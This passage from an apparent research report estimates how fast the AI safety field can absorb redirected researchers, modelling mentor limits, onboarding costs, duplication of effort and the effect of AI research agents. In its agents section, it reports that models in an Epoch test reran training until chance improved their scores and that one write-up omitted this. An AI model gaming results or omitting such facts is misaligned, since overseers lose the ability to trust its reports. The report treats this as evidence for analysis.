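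MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. A year earlier, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, there were 98 fellows and 57 mentors, or 1.7 fellows per mentor, and 115 people had applied to be mentors. The programme used only about half of those applicants. It may have judged the rest unsuitable, or lacked the money and space for more fellows. Either way, the number of willing mentors was not the only limit on its size.

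Mentors may have little time to spare even though each has few fellows. Most mentor alongside a full-time job, and a fellow who gets an extension of six to twelve months will still need help when the next group arrives. Some mentors take on many people over the years. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, has supervised about 60 fellows.

Across the field, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice the working estimate of 1,000 incumbents. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many still have unfilled places. The review, which relies heavily on material from MATS, finds that research managers are especially hard to hire. So the field can already give many people several months of light supervision, but redirected researchers need permanent jobs with daily guidance, which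 are much scarcer.

### Growth from 100 mentors

A simple calculation shows how the number of mentors limits growth. Suppose the field starts with 100 mentors, each mentor takes on three newcomers a year, and training lasts a year. Suppose also that one newcomer in five eventually becomes a mentor and that nobody leaves the field. Three newcomers per mentor is more than MATS mentors take on but fewer than a full-time manager could handle.

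The result depends on how soon newcomers can become mentors. The table shows how many newcomers the field can take each year if they need three years, two years or one.

| Year | Mentor after 3 years | Mentor after 2 years | Mentor after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 300 | 300 | 480 |
| 3 | 300 | 480 | 768 |
| 4 | 480 | 660 | 1,229 |
| 5 | 660 | 948 | 1,966 |
| Total | 2,040 | 2,688 | 4,743 |

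With a three-year wait, the first 60 new mentors are ready at the start of the fourth year, and intake rises to 160 × 3 = 480. With a one-year wait, they are ready at the start of the second year, and intake grows by 60% each year from then on. Over five years, the field could take more than twice as many people with the one-year wait as with the three-year wait.

An experienced researcher probably needs about two years to learn which safety questions are worth asking. Redirected researchers who have led teams are the obvious candidates to mentor after only one year, since they already know how to run a project and manage people. But they could supervise the engineering well and still assign three people to an unimportant question. Mentoring after one year might work if an existing safety researcher chose the questions and the newcomer managed the people. Otherwise the two-year column is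 more realistic.

None of this helps in the first year, when all the mentors are incumbents. If a quarter of the 1,000 incumbents could supervise three people each, the field could take 750 newcomers. At the midpoint of the earlier range for s, a pause that freed 2,500 people would bring in about 625 newcomers who stay, so there would be just enough mentors. If companies instead kept those 2,500 people on the payroll and assigned them to safety, well over 1,000 would probably need mentors.

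A single company would reach its limit sooner, because it can't easily borrow another company's mentors. A company with 200 safety researchers, a quarter of whom can supervise, could take on 150 newcomers in the first year. If it reassigned 500 capabilities researchers, most would have to teach themselves.

### What a newcomer costs

The best-known account of how much of existing staff's time newcomers take up (c in the formula) comes from software. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". This became known as Brooks's law, though he called it an outrageous oversimplification.

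In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. Only two people do planned work that month, so seven person-months remain. Five people could finish those in 1.4 months, a little over two weeks sooner than the original three would have finished alone. But the team also has to divide the work again among five people, which wastes some finished work, and spend longer testing the result. According to Brooks, these extra tasks use up the gain.

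Communication also takes time. If everyone on a team of n people must coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A team of five has 10 pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225.

Studies of real projects partly support Brooks. Some studies of projects on the code-sharing website GitHub found that productivity falls as teams grow, while others found that it rises. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to explain this conflict in *Big Data = Big Insights?* and found a fall in their own large collection of projects. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the analysis with four different measuring tools and found a fall with each. But these studies compare teams of different sizes rather than following one team after newcomers arrive. Output per person can also fall while total output rises.

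Adding people requires less extra communication when they can work separately. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes a 2009 study of KDE, a large free-software project, in which 300 developers needed no more communication than ten had needed at the start. The study suggests that Brooks' law still held among the core developers. Safety research is probably similar, because two teams that test different monitoring methods rarely need to talk. But the few people who decide what everyone should work on have to talk to each other, and a large transfer would give them much more to discuss.

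Three figures help to estimate c. In Brooks's example, one experienced person trains two newcomers for a month, so each newcomer takes half of that person's time. MATS mentors spend much less. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours are not uncommon at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group. That is 0.025 to 0.075 of a mentor's 40-hour week. Messages, drafts and planning probably double it, and MATS also employs research managers who meet most fellows every week. The third figure is the estimate that one manager makes room for five to ten hires, or 0.1 to 0.2 of a manager per hire.

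A reassigned researcher will probably need more help than a MATS fellow at first, because nobody selected them for their ability to work on safety with little guidance. If each takes up half of an incumbent's time in the first month, as in Brooks's example, and a tenth in each of the next five, the average over six months is (0.5 + 5 × 0.1) / 6, or about 0.17. The later values in the table are guesses based on the idea that newcomers gradually start to manage one another.

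| Time since arrival | Incumbent time per newcomer | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 0.15 | 0.05–0.3 |
| Months 7–12 | 0.1 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Years 2–3 | 0.05 | 0–0.1 |

The top of the range accounts for mentors usually being among the best researchers. If a mentor produces twice as much as the average incumbent, the field loses twice as much research for each hour they spend on a newcomer. A large transfer would also take the field's best people away from much of their research, because a mentor with three newcomers would spend 45% of their time on them in the first six months.

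Good organisation can reduce the time that experienced staff spend on each newcomer. A reader of the software blog Shape of Code described a method in which one experienced person answers all the newcomers' questions, so that everyone else can keep working. If that person looked after 20 newcomers full-time, each newcomer would take up 0.05 of a full-time person's work. This should work well for questions about code and computing systems, but less well for advice on what to study, which takes more thought and differs between projects.

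### When newcomers cost more than they return

A newcomer repays the time spent on training only by staying long enough afterwards. Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks’ law* (2014) derives a simple condition:

Time left after training > training effort / newcomer's rate of output

The blog reports finding no data to put into it, but the estimates so far give a rough answer. If a newcomer takes up 0.15 of an incumbent's time for six months, training uses 0.9 months of the incumbent's time. A reassigned researcher with a p of 0.64 and an r of 0.7, who has reached 0.6 of their lasting level, produces 0.64 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.27 of what an incumbent does. Dividing 0.9 by 0.27 gives 3.3, so the field gains if the newcomer stays for more than about three months after training.

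That is too optimistic, because newcomers still need some help after six months and some leave before their output has made up for any of the incumbents' time they used. To include both, we can assume that for every four people who stay, one more arrives and soon leaves. People who never arrive use none of the incumbents' time, which lowers c for a pause, since c is an average over everyone the redirection was meant to move. The next table uses the middle values of all the factors and assumes that everyone who arrives has a mentor. Its last column shows how long it takes for the newcomers' total output to make up for the incumbents' time they have used.

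| Route | q, months 1–6 | c, months 1–6 | q, months 7–12 | c, months 7–12 | Months to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching by choice | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Reassignment within a company | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 13 |
| Pause, with people free to choose their next job | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 10 |

On every route, newcomers take more research time from incumbents than they add in the first six months. For reassigned staff, the first year as a whole is a small net loss. If supervision takes 0.3 of an incumbent's time in the first six months, reassigned staff need about 18 months to make up for it. If supervision time is at the bottom of both ranges for the first year, they roughly break even from the start. This uncertainty matters little for a permanent transfer, because q is several times as large as c after the first year, but it matters a great deal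 for a six-month pause. The pause would probably lower safety output while it lasted, and if the newcomers then went back to capabilities work, the field would never recover the time spent supervising them.

### The MIT Radiation Laboratory

The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) grew much faster during the Second World War than the number of available mentors would seem to allow. It opened in late 1940 to build radar sets small enough to fit in an aircraft. It had about 30 physicists at the start of 1941 and nearly 4,000 employees by 1945, although many of these were technicians, machinists and clerks. Most of the first recruits were nuclear physicists who had never worked on radar.

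In January 1941, about two months after the laboratory opened, a radar set on the roof picked up echoes from buildings across the river, and by February it could detect an aircraft. Equipment that soldiers could rely on took much longer. A radar that automatically aimed anti-aircraft guns reached combat in early 1944, three years after work on it began. By the end of the war the laboratory had designed about 100 systems, which by the usual count made up almost half of all radar deployed.

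Several conditions helped. Everyone agreed on the goal of finding aircraft, ships and submarines at a distance. British scientists had just brought over the cavity magnetron, which could produce short waves at high power, so the physicists started with the hardest component already working. Edward Bowen, a British radar expert, stayed to advise them. Many of the recruits had built particle accelerators, so they knew a lot about powerful radio equipment, the kind of related knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal consider essential. The work also divided neatly into transmitters, receivers, antennas and displays. Because of the war, the laboratory had plenty of money and its pick of the country's physicists.

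The recruits had very few radar experts to learn from, but they managed because the equipment showed whether an idea worked, often on the same day. Quick and reliable tests can therefore partly replace mentors, and the calculation with 100 mentors is too pessimistic for work that has such tests. However, this is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded.

Safety research has some of these advantages. Many capabilities researchers know as much about training large models as the physicists knew about radio equipment. AI companies can supply computing power and money, and separate teams can run experiments without much coordination. The goal of production safeguards is fairly clear, and attackers may find a weakness within days, so a company could probably assign hundreds of engineers to them with only a few experienced people to guide the work.

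The rest of the field is less like radar, because it has no agreed goal and no equivalent of the magnetron. A radar set that found aircraft in tests would usually find them in combat too, but a model's good behaviour in a safety test is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. Newcomers still need an experienced colleague to help them interpret their results, so the limit on mentors applies in full to this work. A large transfer of researchers would therefore tend to fill the parts of the field that have quick tests, whether or not those parts need the most people.

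### The doubling of the NIH budget

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) expanded more slowly and had more trouble. Congress doubled the NIH's budget from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, or 15% a year. Research became more expensive over that period, so the real increase was closer to two thirds. After 2003 the budget almost stopped growing.

The field easily took in junior researchers. Lab heads used their larger grants to hire more doctoral students and postdocs, and universities put up new buildings, expecting growth to continue. The new researchers began applying for their own grants just as funding levelled off. The share of applications funded fell from about 30% during the doubling to about 20% in 2006. Scientists spent more time writing proposals, and many young researchers waited longer to become independent.

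It is harder to tell how much science the extra money produced. The number of American biomedical papers rose much less than the budget. But paper counts don't measure quality, some of the money went into equipment and buildings that lasted for decades, and discoveries often take longer than five years.

The NIH had no single goal like the radar project's and could not test most results quickly. Its difficulties came from a temporary rise in funding that permanently increased the number of people who needed it, not from a shortage of mentors, since it had thousands of experienced scientists to train newcomers. AI safety already shows signs of the same pattern, with twice as many fellows in a year as established researchers. A pause could make the problem much worse if governments or donors paid for thousands of new safety jobs and lost interest when the pause ended.

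Both the NIH's experience and the limited number of mentors favour a steady expansion. If the field has 100 mentors who can each take three new people a year, it could admit 300 people a year for three years and give everyone a mentor, while admitting all 900 at once would leave 600 without one. But if the most dangerous AI systems are only two years away, the last 300 would arrive too late to help. It might then be better to admit everyone at once, accept that 600 will be poorly supervised, and give them the work that can be tested most quickly.

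## What happens to output per person as a field grows quickly

Even if every newcomer had a mentor, doubling the number of researchers would probably not double the amount of research. People working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery, and once researchers have found a field's easy results, the remaining ones take more effort. Both effects reduce output per person, but they have different consequences when a field expands suddenly.

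### Duplication and harder ideas

Suppose ten researchers each spend a year inventing a monitor to catch models that cheat on tests, and two of them invent the same one. The field gets nine different monitors for ten years of work. One person working alone for ten years would not have duplicated anything, but the first monitor might have taken six months and the last one three years, because that person would have used the obvious ideas first.

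Economists use an equation with a separate term for each effect. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology or knowledge, and the left side is its growth rate. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The crowding exponent λ, here applied to the growth rate, accounts for duplicated work. If the exponent β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder.

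With a constant number of researchers, the equation also gives the time needed to get from a level A₀ to a higher level A₁:

Time = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (β × θ × I^λ)

Doubling I divides this time by 2^λ, whatever the value of β. So the difficulty of ideas affects how long a goal takes, but not the proportion by which extra researchers shorten that time. A safety goal that would take the present field ten years would take 6.8 years with a field twice as large if λ is 0.55, and 7.6 years if λ is 0.4.

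β matters more for how far a field gets in a fixed time, because a larger field reaches the hard problems sooner. But for comparing a field with and without newcomers, λ is the more important number.

### Why the history of computer chips cannot settle λ

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on research productivity. It found that each doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which has happened about every two years for decades, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, so growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of about 41.

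The number of chip researchers grew 18-fold over more than 40 years, and the easy improvements were disappearing throughout, so these figures don't show that adding researchers is nearly useless. Different values of λ fit the same rate of chip improvement. If λ is 1, there was no duplication and ideas became 18 times harder to find. If λ is 0.5, the larger workforce did only √18, or about 4.2, times as much useful research, and ideas became about 4.2 times harder to find.

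The equation shows why. When A and I both grow at steady rates, it reduces to

λ / β = growth rate of A / growth rate of I

Chip density grew by about 35% a year (compounded continuously) and research effort by about 7%, so λ is about five times β. That ratio fits a λ of 1 with a β of 0.2, but also a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. Erdil and colleagues calculate that estimating λ and β separately takes at least four observations of A, and more if the data are noisy. Safety research has none, because there is no agreed measure of the field's level of knowledge.

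### What a larger field would produce

The next table starts from about 600 researchers, McAleese's count for 2025, and assumes that newcomers are as good as incumbents and have finished learning the field. Only the proportions matter, so the results would be the same for a field that started with 1,000.

| Researchers | Total output, λ = 0.55 | Output per person | Total output, λ = 0.4 | Output per person |
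|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,200 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| 3,600 | 2.68 | 0.45 | 2.05 | 0.34 |

Newcomers add less to total output than they produce themselves, because they also make some of their colleagues' work redundant. If λ is 0.55, 3,000 newcomers add 1.68 times the field's original output. Each adds about a third of what a researcher produced before the expansion, or about a fifth if λ is 0.4. Even the first newcomer adds only 0.55 or 0.4 of the original average, because the slope of the curve at the starting point equals λ.

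Real newcomers would add less. If each adds half as much as an incumbent after subtracting mentors' time, reaching the second row takes 1,200 newcomers instead of 600.

### Where the estimates of λ come from

Most values in current use come from people who forecast how fast AI will improve. Forethought uses 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and says it knows of no good evidence for the figure. Tom Davidson, a co-author of that analysis, used 0.7 in a separate model and 0.4 in an online discussion, where he mentioned that another researcher saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2.

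The researcher he was answering found 0.4 hard to believe, because it implies that 1,000 people achieve only as much as one person who thinks 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4 is about 16). But it also implies that growing from 100 people to 1,000 is equivalent to making the original 100 think 2.5 times as fast, which seemed reasonable to the researcher, who settled on about 0.55 for realistic changes in size. If the objection is right, λ is higher in small groups, where people can easily avoid each other's topics, and falls as groups grow.

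The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI systems will automate programming and research, uses about 0.5, but only for coding labour. These forecasters read and comment on one another's work, so the similarity of their numbers is weak evidence that the numbers are right.

Statistical estimates tend to be lower. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists results from older studies of the United States and other rich countries. Most are between 0.1 and 0.5, though one range reaches 0.85. Sequeira and Neves combined many such studies in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020), and Erdil and colleagues interpret the result as fairly strong diminishing returns.

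These estimates are probably too low for this purpose. Several of the older studies measure output by patents, and changes in patent law can make patent counts rise or fall for reasons unrelated to research. Growing fields may also hire less productive people, which looks like duplication in studies that count heads. The formula for redirected researchers already accounts for lower ability through p, so using a λ estimated from headcounts would count part of the loss twice.

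Even a long record of one technology may not be enough to estimate λ. Erdil and colleagues looked at software such as the chess engine Stockfish, whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. Counting chess programmers would hardly have predicted that jump. They report that it is often impossible to show statistically that λ is above zero. Taken literally, a λ of zero would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference.

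### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

A sudden influx of researchers gives a cleaner test than decades of smooth growth. Borjas and Doran (2015) studied an unplanned influx in *Cognitive Mobility*. After 1992, more than 1,000 mathematicians, about a tenth of the Soviet total, left the former Soviet Union, and around a third of them settled in the United States. Those who settled there increased the number of American mathematicians by only 1.1%, but before 1992 they had published as much as 3.4% of the American total.

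The newcomers were concentrated in certain subjects. Soviet mathematics had developed with little Western contact, and differential equations made up nearly 18% of its papers, compared with about 5% in America. Borjas and Doran called the ten largest Soviet fields "Soviet-style" and the other 63 "American-style". They used a database of about 711,000 papers to follow Americans who had started their careers in each group before the influx.

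In theory, the Americans could have moved toward or away from the subjects their new colleagues worked in. New colleagues bring ideas and techniques, which should attract people to a subject, but they also compete for problems, jobs and attention. Because changing subject is hard, people should move only if one of these effects is much larger than the other.

American mathematicians moved away from the crowded fields. Before the influx, those whose first paper was in a Soviet-style field wrote 30 to 35% of their later papers outside those fields. By 2005 the share had reached about 50%. Among those who had started in American-style fields, the share of papers in Soviet-style fields stayed near 20%. After adjusting for experience and for fixed differences between people, Borjas and Doran estimate that the share of papers written outside the starting group of fields rose about 12 percentage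 points more for the first group than for the second. New mathematicians also avoided the Soviet-style fields, which accounted for 32% of first papers before 1992 and 25% afterwards.

The result is good evidence that crowding can outweigh the benefit of new colleagues, even when the newcomers are excellent. It doesn't give a value for λ, because mathematicians may leave when jobs and journal space are scarce even if the field's total output is rising. Changes in fashion over the 15 years could also explain some of the shift. If newcomers to safety bring their own salaries, as reassigned staff do, incumbents will have less reason to leave.

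Moves to a new group of fields began to increase about five years after the influx, and mathematicians who changed field took longer to produce their next paper. The most productive mathematicians were the least likely to leave their field, perhaps because they gained the most from working near talented newcomers. A large transfer into an area such as interpretability might likewise push some incumbents into less crowded topics. That would eventually reduce duplication, but the incumbents would lose research time while they learned.

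### Whether alignment researchers stack

In 2023, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large does not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, everyone with enough vision to open a promising research direction opens a different one. For example, he saw no synergy between the work of Yudkowsky and Christiano, and thought that adding Wentworth did little to speed up either. He thought support staff and like-minded colleagues might make a researcher with that kind of vision about twice as fast. He had tried several ways to get research leaders to work together on one direction, and had failed.

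Soares's explanation is that there are very many possible approaches and few people with a useful intuition about any of them, so two such people rarely share an approach. In his toy model, every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of work. The solution therefore arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join. He acknowledges that real approaches take different lengths of time, so more people should shorten the wait somewhat.

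How much parallel approaches shorten the wait for a first success depends on how widely their completion times vary. Suppose every approach takes between 20 and 40 years, with each length equally likely. One approach then takes 30 years on average, and the fastest of ten takes about 22. If instead each approach has the same chance of success every year, with an average wait of 30 years, ten independent approaches produce the first success after three years on average, which is perfect stacking. Safety research probably lies somewhere between these cases, since any serious approach needs some minimum amount of work but nobody knows in advance which will succeed.

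Many separate directions also mean little duplication. If each has a 5% chance of working before a deadline, 10 give a 40% chance that at least one does, and 20 give 64%. If each has a 1% chance, going from 10 to 20 nearly doubles the chance of at least one success, from 9.6% to 18.2%. These figures hold only if the directions fail independently. If most of them depend on the assumption that tests on current models reveal how later models will behave, a mistake in that assumption could make those directions fail together.

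One critic of Soares also pointed out that hardly any large project stacks in his sense. A million people could not build a power plant a thousand times faster than a thousand people, so alignment is not unusual in this respect. Soares's failures could reflect the difficulty of managing independent people as much as the nature of the problem.

For a large transfer, the more worrying part of Soares's argument is that a leader can use only limited help. Most redirected researchers would, at least at first, run experiments for somebody else rather than open new directions. If support can only double a leader's speed, a few helpers per leader may be enough, and the rest would add little. But one of the MATS hiring study's authors thought a single line of research could absorb more than 100 experimenters. That estimate seems more realistic for evaluations and safeguards, where people can test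 many models and attacks separately, while Soares's view fits theory better.

### A limit on how many people can help at once

Even with a low λ, progress can become arbitrarily fast if enough people join the field. The economist Philip Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make at least twice as many robots by repeating what it already does. But when two research teams do the same work, most of the second team's effort is wasted, because a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing.

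Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They have to identify an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on the result, and no number of engineers can do all of that in ten minutes. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more people work in parallel, but somebody has to develop those tools first. He therefore proposes that the usable amount of research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current methods can divide, coordinate and put back together.

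Suppose the safety field could use at most 1,500 researchers today. At a λ of 0.55, growth from 600 to 1,500 researchers would multiply output by about 1.66. Growth to 3,600 would also multiply output by about 1.66, instead of the 2.68 expected without a limit, until better tools or clearer research plans raised the limit.

The figure of 1,500 is invented, and Trammell himself thinks that a shortage of researchers has historically been the tighter constraint. His main concern is the vast number of automated researchers that AI might provide, not a few thousand people. AI companies already employ large numbers of capabilities researchers productively, which suggests that it is possible to organise a safety field of similar size. But capabilities teams can divide their work around agreed measures, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard. Where safety researchers disagree about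 what counts as progress, the limit could be much lower.

The limit is also more likely to matter in a short pause, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If each training run takes three months and depends on the one before, only two fit into six months, however many people are available. Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time. This would come much closer to measuring λ than long-run growth data do, although a problem with a clear score would resemble only part of safety research.

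### Computing power as the other input

Machine learning researchers need computing power as well as time. If a team doubles in size but its computing power stays the same, people have to wait longer for experiments, use smaller models or run fewer checks. They can partly compensate by planning more carefully, so output still rises, but by less than if computing power had doubled too.

Forethought's model includes both inputs. It combines labour L and computing power C as

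Research input = L^α × C^(1−α)

and makes the speed of progress proportional to this input raised to the power λ, at any given level of technology. Its middle values are 0.5 for α and 0.6 for λ. When people and computing power both double, progress is 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast. When only the people double, the exponent on labour is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and progress is only 1.23 times as fast.

According to Forethought, AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* guessed that having only a tenth of their computing power would slow their progress by 40%. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.22 on computing power, because 10^(−0.22) is about 0.6. Suppose λ is 0.55 when computing power per person stays constant. If the field grows while total computing power does not, each person's share shrinks, and λ falls to 0.55 − 0.22, or 0.33.

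The two calculations nearly agree, but both use guesses about capabilities research, and some safety work needs much less computing power than that. Theorists need hardly any, and people who test an existing model don't have to train a new one. Experiments on how to train the largest models safely need a great deal, and many capabilities researchers have their most useful experience in this kind of work.

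Forecasters also disagree in part because they define λ differently. Some use it only for duplication between people, while others include the shortage of computing power that comes with a larger team. A forecaster who estimates 0.6 under the first definition may therefore agree with one who estimates 0.3 under the second.

A company could easily move researchers to safety and forget to move computing power with them. Suppose a company has 1,000 capabilities researchers with 95% of its research computing power and 100 safety researchers with 5%. If it moves 500 people to safety without changing those shares, each safety researcher will have a sixth as much computing power as before, and about a twenty-third as much as each remaining capabilities researcher. To keep the original amount per safety researcher, the company would have to raise the safety share to 30%.

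Promises of computing power are a poor guide to what teams receive. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got the 20% share of computing power it was promised. A company short of chips for its products has a strong reason to delay giving computing power to safety teams, while moving staff to those teams is easy and visible. Any plan for redirection should therefore state the computing power per researcher as well as the number of researchers.

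### A range for λ

The table gives a separate range for each of the two cases. The ranges are judgements, because the direct evidence is so weak, and they apply to a field whose labour grows up to about sixfold.

| Total computing power for safety | λ | Middle value | Output if labour doubles | Output if labour grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows in step with labour | 0.4–0.7 | 0.55 | 1.46 | 2.7 |
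| Stays the same | 0.15–0.45 | 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.7 |

The first range starts above most of the older statistical estimates because those partly measure falling ability among researchers and missing inputs. Its upper end reflects the field's small size and the many directions that few people have tried. Duplication between companies is a reason to expect less output per person, because firms that keep their safeguards secret may each have to invent the same ones.

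Reassigned staff belong in the first row if their computing power moves with them, and in the second if it stays with their old projects. Researchers who leave for nonprofits are closer to the second row, unless a funder or government buys them access to chips. A pause could put people in either row. It would free up capacity in large data centres, but the owners might use that capacity to serve customers, and a law limiting large training runs could also block some of the safety experiments that need them.

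## How AI research agents change the value of an extra human researcher

The estimates so far assume that people do all the research, but AI agents now do part of it. An agent is an AI system that can plan a task, write and run code, and act on the results for hours without help. The *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 describes how agents at AI companies write code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Most redirected researchers would arrive with the skills that agents are taking over but without the judgement that remains scarce, so agents could greatly change the value of adding these researchers.

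### What agents have done in tests

METR, the testing organisation, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and its tentative view that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main conclusion.

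If the estimate is right, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Better models come partly from larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace requires research methods to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speedup in research methods. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

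Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the speed-up to AI. He assumes that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. A company whose researchers become ten times as productive has good reason to give them ten times as much computing power for experiments. Labour then accounts for only 55% of the combined gain, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%. AI's share was larger if Anthropic could not get the extra chips.

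*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) gives a more direct measurement from a small pilot experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each one either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of people with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster either group was than people without AI. The task also had a clear score, which much safety research lacks.

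Agents do much worse when they have to find a new idea on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the results with a human-developed technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and one wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats. Newer models that probably knew the human technique from their training data did better but still failed to match it.

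In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for GPUs. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. Their first hypotheses resembled the early ideas of the papers' original authors, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too quickly and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, given one of the questions, failed in much the same way.

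Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. Some members of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. The same restriction may have lowered Fable 5's score in Epoch's test. If so, Anthropic's own staff may have better AI help than either study suggests.

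Very few of these tests concern safety. One of the two unpublished papers, partly from the AI Security Institute, was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The agent was far from answering that question, but its reviewers thought one finding was potentially interesting. Training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it misbehave much more widely, but training it only on the style of such answers did not. Kirgis and colleagues also list a more successful experiment, by Wen and colleagues, on using a weaker model to train a stronger one, the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied. Several agents working in parallel did better than a limited human baseline on a task where a program could score every attempt. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that agents can already do safety research that a computer can grade,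 while people still have to do most of the rest.

### When an extra person gains or loses value

The same agents can raise the value of one newcomer and lower that of another. Suppose a safety project needs one week of judgement (choosing the question, designing the test and interpreting the result) and four weeks of execution (writing code and running experiments). An experienced researcher working alone completes ten projects in a 50-week year.

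A newcomer who can only execute is just as valuable, because the experienced researcher can spend less time on experiments and supply the judgement for more projects. Each of the first four newcomers adds ten projects. With four, the experienced researcher spends the whole year on judgement and the team completes 50 projects.

Now suppose agents cut the human part of execution from four weeks to a quarter of a week. The experienced researcher can then complete 40 projects alone but still cannot supply judgement for more than 50, so the four newcomers together add only ten projects and have almost nothing to do.

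| Projects added per year | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher, alone | 10 | 40 |
| Newcomer who needs twice as long for judgement, alone | 8.3 | 22 |
| Each of four newcomers who only execute | 10 | 2.5 |

The newcomer in the middle row completes almost three times as many projects with agents as without. But the experienced researcher gains even more, so the newcomer's output relative to the experienced researcher's, q, falls from 83% to 56%. Agents can therefore lower q while making every newcomer more productive. The lower q matters for comparing newcomers with incumbents, but a company that wants more safety research should care about the 22 projects.

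The example also assumes that an agent's results take no longer to check than a colleague's. If misleading write-ups doubled the time needed for judgement to two weeks, the experienced researcher would complete 22 projects instead of 40, and anyone who could take over some of the checking would be valuable again. Capabilities researchers should be good at some of this checking. Someone who has trained many models knows how much scores vary by chance and would probably notice if an agent had repeated a run until it got a good score, but they may miss that a test of deception is measuring something else.

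### How far judgement can stretch

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, is more optimistic about extra people. In his model, a laboratory has a leader with a fixed amount of judgement, C, who directs an amount of execution, X:

Output = C^(1−β) × X^β

With β between 0 and 1, each additional unit of execution adds less than the last. AI makes execution cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it, but also takes over some of the tasks that people used to do. The number of people it employs depends on which effect is larger. If σ is the share of tasks that AI does and r is the cost of an AI task relative to a human one, then

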